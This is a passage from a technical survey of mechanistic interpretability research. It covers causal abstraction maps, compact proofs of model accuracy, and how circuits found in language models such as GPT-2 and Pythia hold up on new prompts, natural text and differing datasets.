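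A map that exists in theory may still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They trained a three-layer network on a version of the comparison task that used vectors instead of shapes. As maps, they compared rotations with a reversible neural network, which can also bend and stretch the space of activations. With rotations, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones. With the more complex map, it fitted every layer nearly perfectly, so the apparent finding about where the network holds its two comparisons depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps also reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer of a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

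The next experiments used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, then outputs the name that hasn't been repeated. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a complex map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training.

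The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. A simple check would also catch them, because they give the wrong answer even without a swap. But this check doesn't help when a network does solve the task and researchers want to know which algorithm it uses.

Even with the complex learned map, IIA stayed near 50% for one of the comparison task's algorithms, which copies the first vector and computes the answer from it in a single step. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it reached more than 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on its training data. A perfect map may exist, but this one had too little capacity to represent it and could only memorise a small set of examples.

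### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This rules out the construction in the proof. In the 410-million-parameter model, the fit of the linear map improved roughly as the model's ability did. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively appealing but say they cannot formally justify treating it as evidence that the model encodes information linearly.

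A linear map can also miss real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store each symbol of a sequence in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. No linear map can separate the two. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model encoded a causal variable non-linearly, though some features need more than one dimension.

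Linearity doesn't guarantee a correct result either. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the linear map's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task itself. They also cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that a swap along a chosen direction can change the output by activating a parallel pathway that doesn't normally control it. Others have replied that these "illusions" depend on how researchers evaluate the swap and define causation.

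The other main response is to test the map on inputs unlike its training data. In the indirect-object experiments, the standard test used new sentences that could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, IIA was low. The perfect scores had therefore depended on familiar names, and the map had not captured a general rule about sentence order. This is strong evidence against that map, but passing such a test would show only that the map extends to new names.

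Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still defend the broad definition. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if some map lets researchers control the network as the algorithm specifies. But an implementation in this sense may explain very little. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that ordinary physical objects implement any computation if the definition of implementation is loose enough.

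They illustrate the gap with a system for the comparison task that has two internal parts. One records whether the left pair matches. The other works out the final answer from all four shapes at once, and the output depends only on this second part. No part of the system checks the right pair separately. But anyone who knows the final answer and whether the left pair matches can deduce whether the right pair does. A map that combines the two parts can therefore recover both of the algorithm's variables, even though the system doesn't compute its answer from them.

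They argue that a good explanation, unlike this one, helps predict behaviour. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the two-step algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed on pairs of arrows, because the same comparison steps apply. The artificial map gives no reason to expect this. They cite work with linear maps in which locating a model's variables helped predict its behaviour on changed versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

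Generalisation is part of the evidence for a mechanism, since a map that works only on the data used to fit it could have been fitted to a different algorithm. But generalisation doesn't settle how complex a map should be. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers who drop the linear restriction have no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

### Compact proofs

Mathematical proofs are one way to make that comparison. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposes that a good explanation of a model should yield a short proof that the model is accurate. A complicated explanation lengthens the proof, and an inaccurate one weakens the proof's conclusion.

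A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows why understanding shortens a proof. It computes the larger of two positive numbers, x and y, with three neurons. The first outputs x − y and the second outputs y − x, except that each outputs 0 when its result would be negative. The third outputs x + y. The network adds the three outputs and halves the total.

To prove by brute force that the network outputs the larger of x and y for all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, we would have to run it on a million pairs. If we know the mechanism, we need only two cases. If x is at least as large as y, the second neuron outputs 0, and the network gives ½[(x − y) + (x + y)] = x. If y is larger, the first neuron outputs 0, and the network gives y. This argument is shorter and covers every other pair of positive numbers.

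A trained network is never this tidy, so researchers usually prove a lower bound on its accuracy instead. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method, they write a program called a verifier, V(θ, E), which takes the model's weights θ and the explanation E. The verifier returns a figure that the model's accuracy over a chosen distribution of inputs cannot fall below. Researchers then judge the explanation by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how little computation the proof needs. These goals conflict:

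| Proof | Computation | Bound | Understanding required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | Most | Exact | None |
| Use an explanation of the mechanism | Less | Usually below the true accuracy | Some |
| State that accuracy is at least 0% | None | Useless | None |

Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers that output the largest of K numbers, a task they call Max-of-K. With 64 possible numbers, brute force means checking about 17 million inputs for K = 4 and 281 trillion for K = 8. An explanation can replace these with far fewer checks. For example, if an attention head attends to the largest number and copies it, a proof can compare numbers two at a time to bound how much attention the head might give to a smaller one. There are only 64² = 4,096 such comparisons, whatever the value of K.

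Gross and colleagues used different amounts of understanding to derive proofs that needed less computation than brute force. They found preliminary evidence that understanding a mechanism makes proofs more compact, and that the tightness of the bound can measure how faithful the explanation is. However, they could not shorten much of the proof for the part of the model that determines what a head copies, as opposed to where it attends. The proofs also didn't lead to any qualitatively new insights about the models.

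The method discourages arbitrary maps by penalising complex explanations, so it does not need a rule that maps must be linear. An explanation that relies on a huge lookup table would have to include the table, and checking every entry could take as long as running the model on every input.

A compact proof is also less likely to mislead than an average score, because its bound holds for the whole input distribution, including inputs that researchers would have missed in a sample. But the bound is only about accuracy, so a proof can leave the model's mistakes unexplained and omit parts that have little effect on accuracy. A weak bound doesn't show that the explanation is false, because a correct but incomplete explanation can also produce one.

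### The dispute over group operations

Proofs have also played a part in a disagreement over small networks that learn group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. For example, the ways to reorder five objects form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. The network receives two members and must output their combination.

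Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks represent each member of a group as a matrix and in effect multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied similar networks and concluded that they sort members into classes called cosets. One coset might contain every reordering that moves the first object to third place. A network can narrow the answer down to one member by combining information about several cosets.

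Both papers passed peer review, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* cites the conflict between them in arguing for a shared platform. Wu and colleagues (2025) reconciled the two accounts, each partly correct, within a single framework. They also turned their own account into compact proofs to test how much of the networks' accuracy it could guarantee.

The case shows how two teams can each find real structure and still give conflicting descriptions of the whole. Peer review did not resolve the conflict, and more evidence for either account alone might not have resolved it. A proof gives rival explanations a common standard, because each has to support a guarantee about the accuracy of the same network. Two explanations can still tie if they yield equally short proofs of equally good bounds.

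Hadad and colleagues (2026) later developed methods for discovering circuits with provable guarantees. An ordinary faithfulness score measures how a circuit performs on a sample of inputs, while a proof that the circuit agrees with the model covers every input in a stated set. Such a proof doesn't show what the circuit's parts compute or ensure that a search on different data would find the same circuit.

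### What keeps proofs to small models

Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. An explanation describes the regular part of a model's weights and leaves out small deviations with no pattern that a proof could exploit. The proof must hold in the worst case, where all these deviations push in the most harmful direction at once.

The three-neuron network shows how damaging this can be. Suppose training had left each neuron's contribution to the answer off by as much as 0.2, and we round the output to the nearest whole number. The errors might cancel enough for the network to be right on all million pairs. But a proof that uses only the 0.2 limit must allow for a total error of 0.6, which is enough to round to the wrong number, so it can't guarantee even one of the answers.

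Worst-case error bounds get looser as models grow. If 100 components each have an error of 0.1 in a random direction, the total error is typically about 1, but it can reach 10 if they all point the same way. Examining the errors individually would tighten the bound but lengthen the proof. Later layers also process the errors of earlier ones, which adds to the uncertainty.

The Max-of-K models avoid several other difficulties because they have one layer, no MLPs and no layer normalisation, and their task has a precise right answer for every input. Ordinary language has no complete list of inputs and right answers. Researchers could define a limited set of inputs, such as the sentences that Wang and colleagues' 15 templates can generate, but a proof for that set would not cover other wording.

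Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of how errors typically combine. This could make the method practical for larger models, but the result would no longer be a guarantee and would depend on the assumption that a model's unexplained errors behave like random noise. That assumption may be false if the errors contain a mechanism that nobody has found.

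## Testing a circuit on new forms of the same task

Proofs about mechanisms are still limited to small models, so researchers usually test a circuit on more data than they used to find it. The extra data can be of four kinds, and each can refute a different part of a claim.

| New data | Example for the indirect-object circuit | What a failure refutes |
|---|---|---|
| More prompts from the same templates | New combinations of names, places and objects | That the circuit matches the model across the whole original dataset, not only on average |
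| Task variants | The same task in other words, or with a word added | That the circuit explains the behaviour beyond its original wording |
| Prompts designed to break the proposed algorithm | Sentences in which both names repeat | The account of what the parts compute |
| Natural text | Sentences from articles in which someone gives someone something | That the model relies on the circuit in ordinary use |

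A circuit fails this test when its output doesn't match the full model's. If the model makes a mistake on a new prompt and the circuit makes the same one, the circuit passes.

### Rare failures within the original templates

A circuit can fail on the same kind of prompts that were used to find it. To find such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared the indirect-object, docstring and Greater-Than circuits with their full models on a million pairs of prompts each. They tested the circuit on one prompt from each pair and replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the other prompt. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two are identical.

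These results are for pairs of prompts matched as in the original studies. For the indirect-object task, both prompts in a pair named the same place and object.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean about 0.015%.

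One of the worst prompts describes Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", with nearly 700 times the probability of its next choice. The prompt is an ordinary one for this task, and its object comes from the task's own list of eight. Such cases are rare, so they barely affect the average.

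The Greater-Than circuit held up much better. Even on its worst prompts, the years it ranked highest were all valid answers.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also ran a harsher test in which any prompt could supply the replacement activations. They considered this fair because the three-step algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object. The indirect-object circuit's average divergence rose to 5.15 and its maximum to 14.64. Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the outputs listed beside them, however. In two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top answer is the same as the model's, although the reported divergence is above 13. The matched test is therefore safer to rely on.

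The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that some components outside it become active only in romantic contexts. They did not look for these components, and "basketball" appears as often as "kiss" among the ten worst pairs in the harsher test. The docstring failures in that test may have a different cause. In seven of the ten worst pairs, the inserted activations came from the same prompt, which had a variable called "file". The circuit usually answered "file" even though the test prompt didn't contain it. The circuit may lack a component that would prevent this, or the ablation may have inserted the wrong answer.

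No random sample can guarantee that researchers have found the worst prompt, but it can limit how common bad failures are. Suppose they want a divergence that 95% of prompts stay below. They can draw n independent prompts, sort the results and take the 96th percentile of the sample as a cautious estimate. This estimate is too low only if at least 96% of the draws happen to fall below the true 95th percentile. For a percentile p and a safety margin ε, the chance that the estimate is high enough is

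F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution for n draws that each have probability p. With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, researchers need 1,282 prompts to be 95% sure. To be 99.9% sure about the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.0005, they need 31,236. The few hundred prompts in a typical circuit study say little about rare failures. If a circuit fails on one prompt in 1,000, a test on 200 prompts will miss every failure 82% of the time.

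*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses proof instead of sampling to check whether a circuit is robust, meaning that its output stays within a set distance of the model's at every point in a continuous region around each tested input. Such a proof rules out failures close to those inputs that sampling could miss. But the region consists of small numerical changes, and swapping "drink" for "necklace" may be too large a change to fall inside it.

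### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues tried the full model on prompts that repeat both names, but left the circuit's behaviour on them to future work. Nainani and colleagues then tested the circuit on three kinds of prompt, with 200 of each. The base prompts had the usual form, with John as the giver and "Mary" as the right answer. The double prompts added "Mary was happy" after the first clause, so that both names occurred twice. The triple prompts also added "Mary sat on a bench".

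The three-step algorithm should fail on both variants because both names repeat in each. A version that removed only the most frequent name would also fail on the triple prompts, because it would remove Mary.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Double | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Triple | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

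The model became less confident but still favoured the right name. Nainani and colleagues say that it chose "Mary" over "John" about 89% of the time on the double prompts, but this figure is the average logit difference converted to a probability, not a count of prompts. The circuit did almost as well as before on the double prompts and slightly better on the triple ones, even though it should not have been able to solve them according to its description.

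The explanation lies in how researchers test a circuit. Nainani and colleagues call it "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject, John. It works as follows:

1. In the base prompts, John is the only name that repeats. The heads that detect repeats therefore needed input from only the second "John", and the published circuit leaves out their connections from other words.
2. In a double prompt, the full model detects that "Mary" repeats as well. One of its S-inhibition heads, head 6 in layer 8, divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John".
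3. Ablating everything outside the circuit removes the signal that "Mary" repeats and keeps the signal that "John" does.
4. With only one signal left, the same S-inhibition head attends more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary". The name movers therefore copy "Mary".

The ablation in effect gives the circuit the answer, because the only repetition the circuit can detect is always of the wrong name. Anyone who checked only the circuit's accuracy would conclude that it generalises almost perfectly. The error is visible only in the comparison with the full model, where faithfulness is far above 1.

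Nainani and colleagues traced the effect through the circuit by comparing how much attention each head paid to the position that favours the right answer and to the position that favours the wrong one. For one duplicate token head and two induction heads, this ratio was close to 1 in the full model but much higher in the circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads strongly favoured the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the full model still usually gets the answer right.

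They then looked for circuits that do match the model on these prompts. Restoring the missing connections from the second "Mary", and also from the third in triple prompts, brought the circuit's logit difference closest to the model's.

| | Base circuit | Double circuit | Triple circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Connections | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Heads shared with the base circuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
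| Connections shared with the base circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Logit difference on its own prompts | 3.119 | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 0.765 | 0.778 |

The added connections lowered the circuit's performance on the task, which made it a more accurate description of the model. The circuit still performs more than a fifth below the model on both variants.

The overlap figures are limited evidence of reuse, because the search began with the published circuit and added only 10 or 20 connections to it. This made a high overlap likely from the start (110 of 120 connections is 92%). Path patching gives better evidence. When Nainani and colleagues measured the effect of every head in the model on the new prompts, the same name movers and S-inhibition heads stood out, and no new head was important enough to add.

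So the model uses the same parts on the new prompts, but the description of what they do no longer fits. "Remove every name that occurs more than once" is a fair summary of what these heads achieve when only one name repeats. When both repeat, the heads receive competing signals, and the result depends on details that aren't part of the algorithm, such as word order. The model does better when "Mary" comes before "John", and an early head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

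Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is true of its heads, but the published set of connections was too small to match the model on either variant.

### Descriptions that fit only familiar data

Researchers often work out what a head does by simplifying its activations until they can see a pattern. The simplified version may match the model only on the data used to produce it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on two-layer transformers trained to close brackets in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. The models were nearly perfect on unseen arrangements of brackets but only about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

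An attention head in the second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open. To simplify it, Friedman and colleagues took its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions in which these vectors varied most. They then put the simplified vectors back into the model and checked whether its predictions changed. With only four directions, the simplified model matched the original almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it often differed from the original, which was still nearly always right. Grouping the vectors into clusters had a similar effect.

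The simplified vectors seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. These features are enough for familiar strings but not for all new ones. A researcher who relied on the simplified vectors would have underestimated how well the model handles new strings.

Another simplification led to the opposite error. It made the head give all its attention to the single best match instead of spreading it over several brackets. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar data didn't guarantee matching it on another.

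Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplifying an attention head changed more of the models' correct predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in another language. This head behaved like an induction head, so it needed to pick out one specific earlier position. Predictions of spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text, changed less. More deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap.

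Using more varied data to make the simplification might help, but Friedman and colleagues warn that a feature can matter for new inputs and still account for so little of the variation that a simplification drops it. They studied small models and simplified one component at a time, so the errors could be larger for a whole circuit. They compare the problem to early research on vision, which used simple bars and grids. Some cells in the retina respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so simple images could not have revealed their function.

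### Circuits on natural text

Natural text is hard to use in automated circuit discovery because sentences differ in length and structure. With a template, researchers can track where the important words are. Without one, they commonly add up a connection's scores over all positions, which can make them miss important connections. If a connection scores +5 at one position and −5 at another, its total is 0 and the method drops it. Small effects at many positions can also produce a higher total than a single large effect.

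Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to measure the effect of letting scores cancel across positions. This changed about 17% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, while switching to a different sample of prompts changed only about 4%.

Haklay and colleagues' method scores each connection separately at each position. To combine sentences of different lengths, it uses a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both have the label "subject", even though one is longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the schemas and applied them to the prompts. The results were best when they also gave it the words that most influenced the model under study.

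In GPT-2 small and Llama 3, the resulting circuits matched the model's top answer with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position. But all three tasks relied on templates. The most varied task used 33 templates to test whether gender stereotypes affect which profession a model links to a pronoun. A schema also requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, and ordinary prose isn't that regular.

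Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, avoid the need to align sentences by finding a circuit for one question at a time. They used multiple-choice questions from standard tests of knowledge and science, and found that the usual normalised faithfulness score is unreliable on them. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on an altered version, while the circuit scored 0.10. The normalised score is (0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16), or about 2.2, because the denominator is so small. Wu and Barez instead divide the absolute difference between the circuit's and the model's scores by the same denominator, subtract the result from 1, and set negative values to 0, which gives this circuit a score of 0.

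Standard discovery methods also struggled. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 26% of the model's connections to do better than a random selection. Wu and Barez noticed on an indirect-object prompt that a circuit found on a paraphrase could match the model when the circuit found on the original prompt did not. They therefore generated several candidate circuits for each question and kept the best. On questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, circuits with 1.3% of the connections then recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average. Choosing the best of several attempts probably inflates this figure. The method handles natural inputs, but it gives up generality because each circuit is meant to explain the model's answer to only one question.

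A more direct test is to find a circuit on a template and then try it on real sentences. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, a 16-layer language model. Their template produced phrases like "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". They found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb.

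To measure how far the circuit controls that choice, they ran the model on one phrase while giving the circuit its activations from the other:

sufficiency = (G_original − G_swapped) / (G_original − G_other)

G is the log-probability of the verb form that fits the original subject minus that of the other form. The three values of G come from the original phrase, the original phrase with the circuit's activations swapped, and the other phrase. On the template they were 3.48, −2.30 and −3.48, which gives (3.48 + 2.30) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%. Necessity is the share of G that disappears when the circuit's activations are fixed at their means.

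| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| New subjects | – | 82% |
| New verbs | – | 85% |
| Relative clause between subject and verb (two types) | 86% and 76% | 89% and 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |
| Adverb added just before the verb | – | 42% |

The circuit worked nearly as well on Wikipedia sentences as on its own template, which is good evidence that it isn't a product of the template. But adding one adverb halved its sufficiency. The full model's preference for the right verb became slightly stronger with the adverb, so components outside the circuit must contribute much of that preference in these sentences. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons near the output work mainly when the verb comes straight after a noun. They don't claim that the circuit is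 complete, and they had already found a second head that carries some of the same information.

Natural text was thus an easier test than a small, deliberate change to the template. An average over 80 sentences can hide failures on a rare construction, as one did for the indirect-object circuit. Planned variants are better for finding where a circuit stops working, though natural text is a better test of whether the circuit matters in ordinary use.

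Sometimes the model itself fails on a variant, and a circuit can help explain why. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) identified the circuits that models use for problems written in numerals, then measured how active those circuits were on three formats written in words. When a model didn't use its numeral circuit on a verbal problem, it almost always got the answer wrong. Using the circuit didn't guarantee a right answer, so it seems necessary but not sufficient for these problems.

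Researchers have not settled how often a model switches to a different mechanism when the wording changes. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one variant of a task were faithful to another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), by contrast, rewording an instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data did.

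## When different datasets yield different circuits

When a discovery algorithm finds different circuits on two versions of a task, the model may have a separate mechanism for each version, or it may have one mechanism that the algorithm captured differently each time. Comparing the circuits' connections can't show which is true, because an algorithm choosing between interchangeable connections may choose differently on new data. Researchers therefore also run transfer tests, in which they take a circuit found on one dataset and evaluate it on another.

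Two 2026 studies that used such tests seem to disagree. Rai, Geva and Yao, in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, argue that a model can use several mechanisms for a single task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that circuits with quite different connections can do the same job.

### Evidence for several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well. The four tasks were identifying indirect objects, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. In entity binding, the model is given a list of boxes and their contents, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and must predict what one of the boxes contains.

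They wrote 32 variants of these tasks by changing the number of items, the sentence structure or the kind of label. In one variant, "Mary" became "Person X". Eight others used lists of eight objects, and each variant's questions were about a different position in the list. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of connections. They scored each circuit by its normalised faithfulness on 200 held-out prompts.

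To test transfer from variant i to variant j, they compared two circuits on the same prompts:

shortfall = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here f is faithfulness, Dⱼ is the test set for variant j, and Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the circuits found on the two variants. A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than the choice of test prompts alone could produce, usually about 6 percentage points.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
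|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies about three-quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In its most striking failure, Qwen had to name the eighth object. The circuit found on those prompts scored 0.93 on them, but the circuit found on questions about the first object scored only 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) The eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first object, so this pair counts as transferring one way.

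Rai and colleagues suggest that one-way transfer means either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. In Qwen, both transfer and circuit overlap decreased gradually as the positions moved further apart. This looks more like a changing mixture of mechanisms than a switch between two separate ones. They cite earlier research that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding.

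They treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their best evidence for distinct mechanisms, but some of these failures are weak. For questions about the third and eighth objects in Qwen, one transferred circuit counted as a failure with a score of 0.96, compared with 1.08 for the variant's own circuit. The full model scores 1 by definition, so the transferred circuit matched it more closely. In three other pairs, the smaller of the two shortfalls exceeded the threshold by about two points or less.

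The most consistent result is that in all three models, circuits for names and circuits for "Person X" labels failed to transfer in either direction. Even these two datasets differ in more than vocabulary, since the label adds a word before each letter and the model has to predict a letter instead of a name.

### Two mechanisms in one circuit

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and running EAP-IG on the mixture in Llama:

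| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits from the separate tasks were almost useless on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture did well on both. It shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both, while 2% were in neither. The algorithm had averaged each connection's importance over all the prompts and kept the highest-scoring connections from both tasks. Llama has around a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them can include about 50,000.

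Mixing datasets doesn't always produce a merged circuit. With plain EAP, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. But EAP-IG produced circuits that worked on both tasks for all ten combinations of model and task pair. So if a dataset meant to cover one task contains prompts that the model handles in different ways, researchers could get a single faithful circuit and wrongly describe it as a single mechanism.

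Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits:

1. Estimate how important each connection is on each individual prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and use a clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
4. Run an ordinary discovery algorithm on each group.

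The method perfectly separated prompts from different tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants, and a fifth pair showed this more weakly. Random grouping produced such specialisation in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

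Rai and colleagues told the algorithm how many groups to make when they tested variants of one task, but researchers with a new dataset wouldn't know that number. Prompts with different layouts may also produce different importance estimates even if the model handles them the same way. Rai and colleagues therefore treat each group as a hypothesis and test it with faithfulness scores.

### Evidence for one mechanism

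Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words in the prompts were. In their main task, copying, the model saw five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five again, and had to produce the target. They grouped words into four bands by their frequency in the model's training text and made one set of prompts from each band. A fifth set sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

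They ran ACDC on three separate samples from each of these five conditions, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits. Overlap in the table is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
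|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different conditions overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same condition, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. But the circuits worked almost as well on other conditions as on their own, so comparing only their connections could misleadingly suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

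The low overlap within a condition suggests that the circuits differ because some connections are interchangeable. If two connections can each do the same job, ACDC may delete either one, and a small change in the prompts can determine which. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters, including Pythia-1.4B.

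They also tested whether activations were interchangeable. When they copied an activation at the final word from one prompt into another, the models with more than 70 million parameters gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This rate was almost the same whether or not the prompts came from the same band. However, they chose the layer where the swaps worked best, which was often near the end of the model. The model may have already computed the answer by then, so the test provides less evidence about the earlier steps.

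Finding no difference is informative only if the method could have detected one. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One opening token signalled that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the models, the two rules depended on different parts, since ablating attention heads damaged only the copying rule and ablating MLPs damaged only the memorised one.

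In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly to new samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and were about 58% accurate on the other rule's prompts, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. So the method can detect separate mechanisms when one depends on attention heads and the other on MLPs. The control doesn't show that the method would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts, as the mechanisms for questions about the third and eighth objects in a list probably do.

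In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, 75 more circuits also transferred broadly. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band, about 2 percentage points.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

How good a circuit looks also depends on which connections researchers leave intact when they test it. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B, but not the one from A to head C. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connection to B. Source-level evaluation keeps everything A sends, including its signal to C, because A is the source of at least one connection in the circuit.

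Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two evaluation methods on the connections that all five conditions shared. Source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B (from about 12% to about 97%). Most of that 97% came from connections outside the circuit. Circuits with the same heads but different connections behave almost identically under source-level evaluation, so it can hide the differences between them.

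Miller and colleagues found with the indirect-object circuit that edge-level scores aren't always lower. Edge-level evaluation is still the appropriate way to test a claim about particular connections.

### Comparing the two studies

The studies agree on copying. Circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants and between rare and common words. These results conflict with those for indirect objects and entity binding, and several differences could explain the conflict.

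| | Rai and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed between datasets | Number of items, sentence structure, labels | Word frequency |
| Models | GPT-2 small and two with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Five with up to 1.4 billion parameters |
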